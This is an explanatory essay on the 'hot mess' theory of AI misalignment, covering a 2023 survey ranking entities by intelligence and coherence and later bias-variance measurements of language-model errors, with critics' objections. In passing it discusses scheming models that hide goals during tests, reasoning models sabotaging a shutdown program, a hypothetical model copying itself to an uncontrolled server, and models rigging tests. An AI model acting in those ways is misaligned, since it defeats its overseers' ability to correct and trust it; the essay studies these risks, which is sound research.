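If an agent's preference between each pair of options is chosen by a fair coin flip, the chance that its preferences contain no cycles is 75% for three options, 37.5% for four, and about one in ten million for ten. An agent that can tell more options apart has many more ways to be inconsistent.

Agents don't set their preferences at random. An agent that gives each option a fixed score and picks the higher one will never have a cycle in its preferences, however many options there are. So whether complexity leads to incoherence depends on how the system works internally, which Sohl-Dickstein's argument leaves open. A more intelligent system may also be better at finding its own inconsistencies. Sohl-Dickstein allows for this, and suggests that people may be doing something similar when they form organizations with a mission. If intelligence and coherence started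 to rise together in AI, Sohl-Dickstein would treat it as a warning sign that systems might competently pursue the wrong goals.

### Language models as dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues give a more technical version of the argument. A dynamical system is anything that moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule, which may include some randomness. Examples include pendulums, the weather and language models, whose state is the text so far and changes with every new token. An optimizer, in this context, is a system that steadily lowers its loss, a number that measures how far it is from a fixed goal.

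Hägele and colleagues write that optimizers of a fixed loss have measure zero in the space of all dynamical systems. Roughly, this means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being one, even though such systems exist. In a blog post on the same research, they add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can move. If the number doubled with each dimension, ten dimensions would require about a thousand constraints and twenty about a million. They conclude that nobody should expect AI to act as an optimizer without considerable effort.

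This is consistent with Shah's claim that every system maximizes some utility function, because Shah lets us choose the function after seeing what the system does. Hägele and colleagues fix the loss in advance, and almost no system qualifies as an optimizer under that condition.

Even with a fixed loss, the chance that a randomly chosen system is an optimizer depends on how strict the definition is. Take a system whose state is a single number *x*, which it multiplies by a constant *c* at every step, and let the loss be *x*². Any *c* between −1 and 1 reduces the loss at every step. If we pick *c* at random between −2 and 2, the chance of getting an optimizer is one half. The chance is zero only if the definition requires one exact value of *c*, such as 0.5.

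RobertM thought the measure-zero argument was so weak that he had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rebut it. The answer he quoted was that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both because training is a directed search rather than a random draw. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this was correct and was the point. Almost every interesting property of a dynamical system has measure zero, so developers have to work for all of them. Pursuing a goal consistently is one such property and having the intended goal is another, and it is unclear which will prove more robust.

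RobertM answered that developers are already doing the work that coherence requires. Sohl-Dickstein countered that developers are working to reduce errors overall, not to change the mix of consistent and inconsistent ones. That seems a fair description of their aim, but their work may change the mix anyway.

The measure-zero argument gives little reason to expect more capable models to be more incoherent. It applies to small models as well as large ones, and to grammar as well as goals. The exponential growth in constraints would suggest that incoherence increases with capability. But larger models, which have more dimensions, write better English than small ones, so a larger space evidently doesn't make every rare property harder to reach.

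### Errors that add up

Hägele and colleagues' other argument is easier to test. Variance, the part of a system's error that differs from one attempt to the next, typically accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it. For example, if someone is rowing across a lake in fog, each stroke might push the boat about a centimeter off course, randomly to the left or right. The average squared error then grows by 1 square centimeter per stroke. After 100 strokes it is 100 square centimeters, so the boat is typically about 10 centimeters off course.

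It doesn't follow that the random *share* of the error grows. Suppose the rower's right arm is also slightly stronger, which pushes the boat 0.1 centimeters to the left with every stroke. This part of the error, the bias, is the same on every crossing. After *n* strokes it is 0.1*n* centimeters, or 0.01*n*² when squared.

| Strokes | Variance | Squared bias | Random share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
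| 10 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% |

If nothing corrects the errors, even a small tendency to err in one direction eventually outweighs the random noise. The random share of the error can grow with the length of a task only if the steps have no such consistent tendency, or if something corrects it better than it corrects the noise. So it was not a foregone conclusion that models' errors would become less consistent the longer the models reasoned or acted, as Hägele and colleagues found.

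Correcting errors along the way limits how much they accumulate. If the rower can see the far shore and removes a tenth of the existing error with each stroke, the variance never rises above 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, however wide the lake is. Hägele and colleagues doubt that AI agents can always do this, because many actions in the real world are irreversible. An agent can't send ten versions of an email and then take the average, but it can rewrite a program that fails its tests. A more capable agent should notice more of its mistakes, but people also give it longer tasks, which have more steps where it can go wrong. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanisms behind their results.

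### Predictions that experiments can check

Shah's objection does not predict how real systems will behave, and was not meant to. The measure-zero argument makes no such prediction by itself, because it would be true whatever training produced. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) challenges people who expect coherent AI to show systems that become more coherent with longer training or greater scale. The remaining arguments can be tested in a similar way.

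| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents repair preferences that cost them something | Agents that can notice losses and change themselves make fewer cyclic choices over time | The cycles continue after repeated, obvious losses |
| Training for long tasks selects for staying on course | More of this training leads to fewer detours and forgotten aims | Agents finish longer tasks but wander just as much |
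| Complexity makes it harder to keep to one goal | With the task and the training method held fixed, larger models behave less consistently | Larger models behave more consistently |
| Consistent pursuit of a goal is harder to learn than the right goal | As models grow, bias shrinks faster than variance | Variance shrinks at least as fast |
| Random errors accumulate without correction | Variance grows with the number of steps, and grows less when the agent can correct itself | Variance stays flat, or correction makes no difference |

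Some of these predictions could be true together. An agent might repair its cyclic preferences and still make more random errors on longer tasks, since choosing between options and carrying out a plan are different activities. The arguments about complexity and training for long tasks conflict more directly, but the result may still depend on what researchers hold fixed. Developers usually make a model larger and train it harder at the same time, so we can't learn how much each change contributed by simply comparing old and new models.

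## The 2023 survey that ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models

Sohl-Dickstein tested the hot mess hypothesis in 2023 by surveying people's opinions. Researchers have no agreed way to measure the intelligence or coherence of an ant, a government and a neural network on one scale. Sohl-Dickstein thought a survey was fair anyway, because arguments about superintelligence (AI much more intelligent than any human or institution) rely on the same vague concepts.

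### How the survey worked

Fourteen volunteers took part, by email or chat. All had or were working toward a PhD, had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both, and knew Sohl-Dickstein personally. They filled fifteen roles, because the person who listed the non-human organisms also ranked entries by intelligence.

| Volunteers | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 | Each wrote one list: well-known machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or human institutions |
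| 5 | Ranked all 60 entries by intelligence |
| 6 | Ranked all 60 entries by coherence |

The entries included an ant, a sloth, an oak tree, the US Congress, GPT-3, and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Sohl-Dickstein kept the people anonymous, except for Elon Musk. The volunteer who chose the people was uncomfortable naming anyone with a reputation for stupidity, so those chosen ranged from about median to high intelligence. The volunteer also listed some fictional characters, which Sohl-Dickstein had decided in advance to analyze separately. Their ranks were useless because some raters grouped them with real people and others gave them the lowest possible intelligence.

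Raters were asked to judge intelligence by capability and to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. The coherence question was worded in three ways: how well the entity's behavior can be explained as an attempt to optimize "a single fixed utility function", how well the behavior fits "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". For AI models, raters were asked to consider how the finished model behaves, not what happens during training.

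Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the volunteers the hypothesis. Each rater received the entries in a random order and ranked them by only one attribute, so that nobody would think about how the two attributes were related. Volunteers also wrote the lists, so Sohl-Dickstein couldn't pick entries that suited the hypothesis. These precautions protect against rankings biased toward the hypothesis, but not against a misunderstanding that all the raters share.

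Each entry's score was the average of its ranks. Sohl-Dickstein also computed a standard error, which estimates how much the average would typically change with a different set of similar raters. For example, if five raters put an animal 10th, 11th, 12th, 12th and 30th from the bottom, its average rank is 15 and the standard error is about 3.8.

### Smarter entries had lower coherence ranks

Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This was true among living creatures (including people), among organizations and among AI models. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a summary by a reader named Jakub, describes the relationship as strong for creatures and AI models and moderate for organizations.

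Sohl-Dickstein writes that the trend also holds among humans, but doesn't plot them separately. One commenter in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a discussion of the survey on the online forum LessWrong, thought the humans alone gave the hypothesis little support. The list included nobody of low intelligence, so a trend among humans would have been hard to see anyway.

Raters also judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain the difference, because greater intelligence lasts in a species only if it helps animals survive and reproduce. He adds in a footnote that evolution doesn't necessarily select for coherence. A peacock's tail, for instance, helps one male compete with another but makes the species less fit.

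Comparisons between categories are the least reliable part of the survey. At least one rater ranked every organization above every individual human in intelligence, because organizations are made of humans and the rater didn't know how else to compare them. According to a commenter on LessWrong, the AI models all seem to have ranked below everything else in average intelligence, including the ant and the oak tree, and only two of the five raters thought GPT-3 was more intelligent than an oak tree. If so, no AI model had the same intelligence rank as a living creature, and comparing AI models with living creatures depends on extending a trend beyond the data.

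Sohl-Dickstein also used rank correlations to check how similar the raters' lists were. A rank correlation is 1 for two identical orders and around 0 for two unrelated ones. Raters largely agreed about intelligence, even across categories, but often disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein argues that the main result holds despite this disagreement because the standard errors are smaller than the effect, but also says that the disagreement should make us suspicious of what the question measured.

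That suspicion seems right, because an average can combine answers to two different questions. Suppose three raters take coherence to mean having a single goal and rank a large company 10th from the bottom, while three others take it to mean that the company's parts work well together and rank it 50th. Its average rank is 30, with a standard error of about 9. Adding more raters who split the same way would shrink the standard error, but none of them would have ranked the company near 30.

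### What raters may have meant by coherence

The three wordings of the coherence question can have different answers. Taken literally, the wording about a utility function doesn't distinguish between entries, because any behavior fits some utility function. Raters must have had something narrower in mind, and several people on LessWrong suspected they were judging simplicity. Lauro Langosco, who led the CoinRun study, pointed out that simple behavior is much easier to describe as maximizing something. For instance, a ball rolling down a hill can be described as minimizing its potential energy.

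Sohl-Dickstein's diagram of the hypothesis puts a thermostat in the corner for very coherent but unintelligent things. A thermostat fits one simple utility function, but only in the setting it was built for. If someone leaves a window open, it will keep heating the room while the heat escapes. Another commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. A thirsty rat might pull the lever and the tree won't, so the rat acts more like something with a goal. But the tree is easier to summarize and may therefore seem more coherent.

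Organizations can differ in the opposite way. A company that makes phones, runs a charity and lobbies for lower taxes has no obvious single goal, but its departments may never get in each other's way. It would do badly on the first wording and well on the third. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thinks the raters were talking about something meaningful, and would agree that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. That is plausible if coherence means that the parts work together, but we don't know which raters, if any, used the word this way.

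More intelligent creatures also have more opportunities to look incoherent. An amoeba can do so little that it can hardly undermine itself. We call it a blunder when a person runs the heater with the window open, but not when a thermostat does, because only the person could have closed the window.

Sohl-Dickstein raises a related problem, that raters may mistake actions they don't understand for incoherent ones. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but they do more things whose purpose we can't see. The survey can't rule this out, because nobody asked the raters how well they understood each entry.

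The choice of entries could also have produced a negative relationship between intelligence and coherence. One commenter pointed out that organizations have to be notable before anyone thinks of listing them. Suppose there were four companies, one for each combination of smart or dull and coherent or messy. The dull, messy one would never become famous, so nobody would list it. Of the remaining three, the dull one is coherent but only one of the two smart ones is, so the smart companies look less coherent on average, even though the two traits were unrelated among the original four. The same could be true of the people and the AI models, since Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known examples of both. This explanation is less likely for the animals.

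### From the rankings to superintelligence

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot experiment with suggestive rather than definitive results. Still, he concludes that building artificial general intelligence is unlikely to produce a system that pursues a wrong goal with superhuman ability, and that people should worry less about this.

Much of the criticism on LessWrong was about this conclusion rather than the data. One long comment restates the argument roughly as follows: an agent can harm another only if it is the more coherent of the two, more powerful agents are less coherent, and therefore superintelligent AI can't harm humans. The commenter replies that the same reasoning would show that amoebas have nothing to fear from people, even though people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. Similarly, the US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence, but everyone in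 the country has to obey the laws it passes.

This is unfair to Sohl-Dickstein, who never says that incoherent AI would be harmless. The post compares the risks of incoherent AI to industrial accidents and misinformation, and according to Jakub's notes, Sohl-Dickstein later found it worryingly plausible that people could lose control of a collection of hot messes. But the examples show that a powerful agent can be dangerous even if it ranks low on coherence.

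The commenter allows that a weaker claim might be true, namely that a powerful agent is less dangerous than its power suggests if it is also less coherent. To use this claim, we would need to know whether coherence falls fast enough to offset the growth in power. We can't learn that from the survey because ranks give only an order, and the difference between 20th and 21st place could be tiny or enormous.

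Several critics also deny that the usual arguments about AI risk require extreme coherence. Jakub argues that if Congress or a random person had the power to achieve almost anything, they would probably still take useful intermediate steps, such as gathering resources, despite being incoherent. Another commenter thinks that a new species with human levels of coherence could kill us or take away our control. This is a strong objection to Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion, since people were among the least coherent creatures in the survey, yet they already dominate the others. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, which is only about the direction of the trend.

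Sohl-Dickstein finds incoherent AI reassuring in one respect, because developers would notice the problem at every stage. A coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with ours. Jakub doubts this. It isn't clear that anyone building DALL-E 2, which generates images from text, could see at every stage that it was incoherent, and a clever system with a consistent goal could pretend to be incoherent.

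The trend may also not continue beyond human intelligence. One commenter expects coherence to increase only at levels well above the average human, and admits that no experiment possible today would test this belief. A reader of Jakub's notes objects that AI comes into being very differently from humans and animals, so we may learn little about AI from a trend among animals.

That makes the AI models the most relevant entries, but their ranks are hard to interpret. The survey included only models that people knew by early 2023, before developers released reasoning models. Also, raters who think an oak tree is smarter than GPT-3 presumably don't mean that the tree is better at tasks.

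The instruction to ignore how effectively an entity uses its intelligence makes the results even harder to apply to AI. Benchmarks measure what a model gets done, so a brilliant but very distracted system would score poorly on them while ranking high for intelligence in the survey. Even if the survey were accurate, then, models with higher benchmark scores could still be more coherent. Langosco argues that it would have been better to rank entities by capability, in the sense of getting more of what one wants in the real world, because AI companies are trying to increase that.

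### The same data in 2026, and a better survey

Hägele and colleagues republished the survey results in 2026 alongside their experiments on language models, with no new raters. They reversed the coherence ranks and labeled the result "error-incoherence", the same name as their measure of models' errors. But the raters had not judged anyone's errors or how much those errors varied between attempts. The paper also reports 15 subjects, apparently counting roles instead of people.

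In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the raters as experts, but their expertise was in brains and machine learning, not in other things they ranked, such as governments and sloths. RobertM calls it "unserious" to present the survey as a separate line of evidence, and thinks that if the survey shows anything interesting, it is that coherence as the raters understood it is unrelated to an agent's ability to harm others. That conclusion goes too far, because the survey didn't ask about harm. But publishing the same ranks twice doesn't make them stronger evidence, and nobody seems to have published a replication or a larger survey since.

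Sohl-Dickstein made the data and code public and suggested many improvements. The most useful would be to vary the definition of coherence. One group of raters could judge how well a single goal explains an entity's behavior, and another how often its parts work against each other. The hypothesis would have stronger support if intelligence went with lower coherence under both definitions. If it did so only under the first, the original result might have reflected the simplicity of an entity's behavior rather than its coherence.

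Sohl-Dickstein would also replace the ranking of long lists with pairwise questions, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. Ranks depend on what else is in the list. Adding ten birds that fall between the ant and the ostrich would widen the gap between them by ten places, although neither animal has changed. Answers to pairwise questions can be converted to Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. On the usual chess scale, a difference of 100 points would mean that about 64% of raters pick the higher-scoring entity. Each rater could answer as few questions as they liked and stick to subjects they know, so the survey could cover many more entities.

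Other proposals are to recruit a broader group of raters, collect entities more systematically, and register the hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. Sohl-Dickstein would also ask about other traits, including trustworthiness and how much damage an entity can do, which would address RobertM's complaint. Two more changes follow from the criticisms on LessWrong. Choosing organizations at random from a register would remove the effect of fame, and asking raters how well they understand each entity would show whether the ones they call incoherent are just the ones they don't understand.

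Sohl-Dickstein thinks it would be better still to replace opinions with measurements. Intelligence already has rough measures, such as IQ for people, brain size relative to body size for animals, and number of parameters or amount of training computation for AI models. Coherence is harder to measure. For an animal or an organization, one could identify its scarcest resource, such as food or money, and estimate what fraction goes to activities that don't serve survival, reproduction or the organization's mission. This requires awkward decisions, such as whether play counts as learning to survive and whether fundraising is part of a charity's mission. For AI models, Sohl-Dickstein suggested measuring how much performance changes when researchers slightly alter the task or retrain the model with a different random seed. Hägele and colleagues later did something similar, but they kept each model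 fixed and varied the examples in its prompt and the randomness in its answers.

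## Splitting a model's errors into bias and variance

Suppose a kitchen scale weighs the same 1,000-gram bag of flour three times and shows 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 grams. On average it reads 20 grams too high, which is its bias. The readings also scatter around their own average, and the variance measures how much. Statisticians square the errors because the two parts then add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance.

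Here the squared errors are 100, 400 and 900, which average about 467. The squared bias is 20² = 400, and the variance, or average squared distance from 1,020, is about 67.

Hägele and colleagues do the same with language models. They ask a model the same question many times, then compute how far its average answer is from the right one and how much the individual answers vary around that average. They define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the error. For the scale it is 67/467, or about 0.14, so most of the scale's error is systematic. For a set of questions, they add up each quantity before dividing:

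error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

Questions with large errors therefore count for more, and questions that the model always gets right don't count at all.

### One model, many attempts

Textbooks usually apply this formula to a training method. A researcher trains many models the same way, but with different samples of data or random seeds, and the variance is how much the finished models disagree. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one model fixed and measure how much its answers vary randomly across repeated attempts at the same question. On knowledge and science tests, they also vary the examples in the prompt, giving the model 30 attempts at each question, three for each of ten sets of examples. They found that 30 attempts give stable estimates for a whole test, though not necessarily for a single question.

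The two uses can give opposite results. If half of a developer's training runs produced models that flatter every user, and the other half produced models that insult every user, a textbook analysis would find a lot of variance. But each model would behave the same way every time, so by Hägele and colleagues' measure its errors would all be bias. Their measure suits questions about how one finished system will fail, but it can't show whether another training run would have produced the same failure.

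### Brier, KL and unit-test versions

Answers to multiple-choice questions are letters, so we need some way to average them. The Brier version, named after a score for weather forecasts, treats each answer as a list of probabilities. Let *y*<sub>c</sub> be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and let *f*<sub>c</sub> be the probability that the model gives to option *c* on one attempt. If the model just names a letter, that option gets 1 and the rest get 0. Writing *f̄*<sub>c</sub> for the average over attempts, and E for "the average over attempts of", we have

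E[Σ<sub>c</sub> (*y*<sub>c</sub> − *f*<sub>c</sub>)²] = Σ<sub>c</sub> (*y*<sub>c</sub> − *f̄*<sub>c</sub>)² + E[Σ<sub>c</sub> (*f̄*<sub>c</sub> − *f*<sub>c</sub>)²].

The left side is the error. On the right are the squared bias and the variance.

The main multiple-choice results use a KL version, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The error on each attempt is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right option, so a confident wrong answer produces a much larger error than a hesitant one. The average across attempts is a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. A probability of zero would make the error infinite, so Hägele and colleagues replace zeros with about one in a trillion.

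For programming tasks, they use unit tests, which automatically check small parts of a program. The target is code that passes every test. The squared bias depends on how far each test's average pass rate falls short of 100%, and the variance depends on how much the results differ between runs. For example, if the code fails a test in 3 of 30 runs, the error for that test is 0.1, made up of 0.01 squared bias and 0.09 variance.

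Hägele and colleagues also report a version that counts answers as right or wrong and treats the most common answer as the average. They don't compute error-incoherence from this version because its bias and variance don't add up to the total error over a set of questions. When the model's usual answer is wrong, a different answer can be right, so more variance can mean less error.

### Two models that are right 90% of the time

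In a simple example that is not from the paper, a model answers a question with two options and picks the wrong one a fraction *e* of the time. Each wrong answer has a Brier error of 2, because it gives the right option a probability of 0 instead of 1 and the wrong option 1 instead of 0. The average error is therefore 2*e*. The average answer gives the wrong option a probability of *e* and the right option 1 − *e*, so the squared bias is 2*e*². That leaves a variance of 2*e*(1 − *e*), and dividing it by the average error gives an error-incoherence of 1 − *e*.

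| Wrong answers (*e*) | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

For a set of such questions, error-incoherence is 1 − Σ*e*²/Σ*e*. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on a test of ten questions. The first always misses the same question and no others, so its error-incoherence is 1 − 1/1 = 0. The second misses every question a tenth of the time, so its error-incoherence is 1 − 0.1/1 = 0.9. Their accuracy doesn't show this difference, but it matters, just as a teacher would want to distinguish a student who skipped one chapter from one who knows the whole book but is careless.

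The example also shows that error-incoherence doesn't measure how often a model fails. A model that misses all ten questions every time scores 0, the same as the one that misses only one. The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that a broken model that gives the same answer whatever the input is extremely "coherent" by this definition, and that a rock is too. Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model but not about the rock, for which the measure is undefined until someone specifies an objective and a way to compare the rock's results with it.

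### Better models can score higher without being more erratic

Error-incoherence only partly separates the type of error from the rate of error, although Hägele and colleagues write in a blog post on the research that it separates the two. Two models with the same accuracy can have very different scores, as above. But on any one two-option question the score is 1 − *e*, so it rises automatically as the model improves.

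In the Brier version, a model that picks among the options completely at random scores only 0.5, however many options there are, although the post also describes a score of 1 as meaning that the errors are random. With four options, the random model's error is 1.5, and half of that is bias because its average answer is far from the right one. A model scores close to 1 on a question only if it is right nearly every time.

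The KL version exaggerates this effect. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran made-up answers through the code that Hägele and colleagues had released. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. This happens because a geometric mean of single-letter answers puts almost all the probability on the most common letter. If that letter is right, the bias nearly vanishes and the model's rare errors all count as variance.

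Graham and colleagues show that, when models answer with single letters, error-incoherence over a whole test is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number of wrong answers. Questions to which a weak model always gives the same wrong answer add to the second number but not the first, so they lower its error-incoherence. Suppose a weak model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions out of ten and gets each of the other five wrong 20% of the time, while a stronger model gets each of the ten wrong 5% of the time. The stronger model departs from its usual answer half as often, but its error-incoherence in the Brier version is 0.95, against 0.13 for the weak model.

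Hägele and colleagues could fairly reply that they set out to describe the remaining errors, and that the stronger model's remaining errors are slips. But the example shows that we can't conclude from a rising score alone that models are becoming more erratic. We also need to know how often they change their answers.

### Other things that count as bias or variance

The full textbook formula has a third term, noise, for errors that no model could avoid. Hägele and colleagues set it to zero, which assumes that the answer key contains no mistakes. If the key is wrong, a good model will consistently disagree with it, which counts as bias. On a test with 100 two-option questions, a model that slips 5% of the time on each question has an error-incoherence of 0.95. If two of the answers in the key are wrong and the model always gives the true answer to those questions, the score drops to 0.67.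 Mislabeled questions therefore make the best models look more coherent, so they can't explain why error-incoherence would increase with capability.

Good strategies can also produce variance. One commenter on RobertM's post noted that in many games the best players choose their moves at random so opponents can't predict them. Suppose a soccer player shoots penalties left or right at random and the goalkeeper saves half of them. If the target is to score every time, half of the error counts as variance, even if no other strategy would do better. The commenter also wants variety from a language model for creative writing. This objection matters little for exam questions, which have one right answer, but it would matter if someone applied the measure to negotiation, research or art.

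Graham and colleagues add that a coherent model might also give different answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model doesn't care which option it picks. They describe an experiment in which reasoning models were told to solve a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown program. This mostly stopped when other researchers made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems. Perhaps the models had interpreted the original instructions differently on different attempts.

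Bias is also a poor sign of a wrong goal. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is consistently wrong, but its mistake isn't evidence that it is pursuing a goal people didn't intend. RobertM distinguishes between lacking an ability and lacking a propensity. Sohl-Dickstein found the wording confusing, since a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. Still, the distinction seems important, because the danger that Hägele and colleagues compare to bias is a system that could do what people want but pursues something else.

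### Would a hidden goal show up?

RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 1. He sees no reason to conclude that this model won't coherently pursue goals that conflict with his interests.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in. If the model did pursue a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, the low bias would suggest that the goal varied between copies of the model and over time. He made an exception for goals that developers had trained into the model by mistake.

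A model's error-incoherence depends heavily on which situations the test covers. Suppose a model makes harmless slips 1% of the time on 999 two-option questions, and on one more it always chooses to copy itself to a server that its developer doesn't control. Its error-incoherence is 0.90, or 0.99 if the test leaves out the last question. The score is high even with that question included because the measure doesn't weight errors by harm, so the harmless slips outweigh the one serious error, even though that error is completely consistent.

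A model that hides a bad goal would try to bring about this second case. RobertM objects that the paper basically assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well during testing and pursue their own goals later. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because a schemer consistently produces an outcome that people don't want, and that is bias. They seem to be talking about different data. Researchers who could observe everything the schemer ever did would find the bias, but if they see only its answers on tests, they will find the honest mistakes of a cooperative model, which may well be mostly variance.

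David Johnston, another commenter, makes a better argument that high variance should be somewhat reassuring. Many people who worry about misaligned AI expect a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such a system would be capable of achieving many things but would pursue the wrong goal. It could usually identify the best action for that goal, and should choose at random only when that works equally well. Its failures should therefore be consistent, like those of the CoinRun player that kept running to the right.

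Johnston also considers a system that picks a new goal at random each time. If it forgot yesterday's goal and picked a different one today, it would keep undoing its own work, which doesn't fit well with being highly competent. So if capable models' failures turned out to be mostly variance, that would be evidence against competent pursuit of a wrong goal, though Johnston doesn't know how strong. He thinks the paper gives only very slight support to the idea that far more capable systems will fail through confusion more often than through scheming.

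RobertM answered that he expects both bias and variance to fall as models improve, and has no firm view on which will fall faster. He thinks a schemer could look friendly but "incoherent" during the measurements either way. This is a good reply for systems that know they are being tested and have a reason to hide their goal. But Johnston's argument still applies to systems that don't hide anything, such as the CoinRun player, and to any schemer once it starts to act on its goal.

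The two sides also disagree about method. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends in bias and variance to predict superintelligent systems' failures more accurately than thought experiments can, since trends in total error have often held from tiny models up to large ones. But Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only against a well-defined target, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, which limits what they can conclude about open-ended goals and hidden objectives.

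### Two sources of bias

Hägele and colleagues divide the bias itself into two parts:

bias = bias<sub>mesa</sub> + bias<sub>spec</sub>.

The first part is how far the model's average behavior departs from its training objective. Its label comes from "mesa-optimizer", a term for a trained system that has itself become an optimizer, possibly of a different goal. The second part, whose label is short for "specification", is how far the training objective departs from what the developers intended.

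Suppose the people in an office want it to be 20°C, but by mistake they train a heating system with a reward that is highest at 22°C. If the system keeps the office at 23°C on average, bias<sub>mesa</sub> is 1 degree and bias<sub>spec</sub> is 2. The CoinRun player had bias<sub>mesa</sub>, because it was rewarded for reaching the coin but ran past it. A programming model that learns to rig the tests has bias<sub>spec</sub> if it was rewarded for passing them.

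The two parts can also cancel. If the same heating system keeps the office at 21°C, it is bad at maximizing its reward, but the temperature is closer to what people want. More training would bring the office to 22°C, which people would like less.

Hägele and colleagues, who developed the measure, believe that misspecified objectives played no meaningful role in their tasks. Where objectives are badly specified, they worry that bias<sub>spec</sub> would dominate, because variance and bias<sub>mesa</sub> would both go to zero as models became more capable. Error-incoherence would then fall toward 0, and the most capable systems would fail most consistently.

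### A narrower name

The first version of the paper called the measure simply "incoherence". RobertM called this extremely misleading because the paper and its blog post switched between the technical definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. Another commenter recalled a 1976 essay that warned AI researchers against a similar habit of naming a new technical quantity after a familiar feature of human minds, running experiments on the quantity, and then announcing discoveries about the feature.

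One of the researchers behind the paper replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The researcher listed two other properties that people might call coherence and that the paper hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt resemble each other. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

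Sohl-Dickstein later apologized for the blog post, which he said was put together much more hastily than the paper. The revised post and paper use "error-incoherence", although both still say "incoherence" in places. He also said the measure is separate from how consistent a model is when it *succeeds*. A model that solves a problem in thirty different ways and never fails has no errors to divide into bias and variance, so it has no error-incoherence.

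Other researchers use "incoherence" for nearly the opposite property. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether the probabilities that models state fit together. For example, someone's probability that it will rain tomorrow should match what they get by combining their probabilities of rain on a cold day and on a warm day. The study words some questions in three ways. A mismatch that scatters around zero as the wording changes counts as "instability", and one that stays away from zero under every wording counts as "incoherence". A model with a large, steady mismatch is therefore highly incoherent in *Latent Coherence*, while Hägele and colleagues would count a large, steady error as bias and give the model an incoherence score near 0.

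## What the error measurements found as models grew and reasoned longer

Hägele and colleagues measured how error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies between attempts, changes with the model's size and the length of its reasoning. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on every kind of task they tried. The results for size were mixed, and critics accused them of emphasizing the results that fit the hot mess hypothesis.

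### Models and tasks

The experiments, run in the summer of 2025, covered three models then near the frontier (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) and Qwen3, a family of openly available reasoning models. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Qwen3 was useful for studying size because its members share one design but range up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Hägele and colleagues repeated the size experiments with Gemma3 and Llama3, two older-style families that reason step by step only if prompted to.

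| Test | Task | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions with four options | Distance from the right option |
| MMLU | General-knowledge questions, 100 from each of 57 subjects | Distance from the right option |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software problems for an agent to fix | Unit tests that the finished code fails |
| Model-Written Evals | Questions about, for example, being disconnected | Distance from the answer labeled as safe |

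Each model made about 30 attempts at every question or software problem. On the software problems, the agent worked at a bare command line and had up to 250 messages and one hour per attempt. If it reached either limit, the attempt was scored as if it had changed nothing.

On the science questions, Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models gave a probability for every option instead of a single letter. They could therefore express uncertainty without being inconsistent, since a model that assigns 50% to A and 50% to B every time has no variance. Single-letter answers produced the same overall pattern.

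### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

For each model, Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the model's average reasoning length on each, divided them into equal-sized groups, and computed error-incoherence for each group. It was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On the software problems, where they counted actions instead of tokens, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

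Models were also wrong more often on questions they reasoned about for longer, so length partly reflects difficulty. Bias and variance were both larger in absolute terms on these questions, but variance grew faster. Human difficulty labels for the GPQA questions hardly predicted how long models reasoned. But models from different companies tended to reason for a long time about the same questions, so length seems to depend on the question as well as the model.

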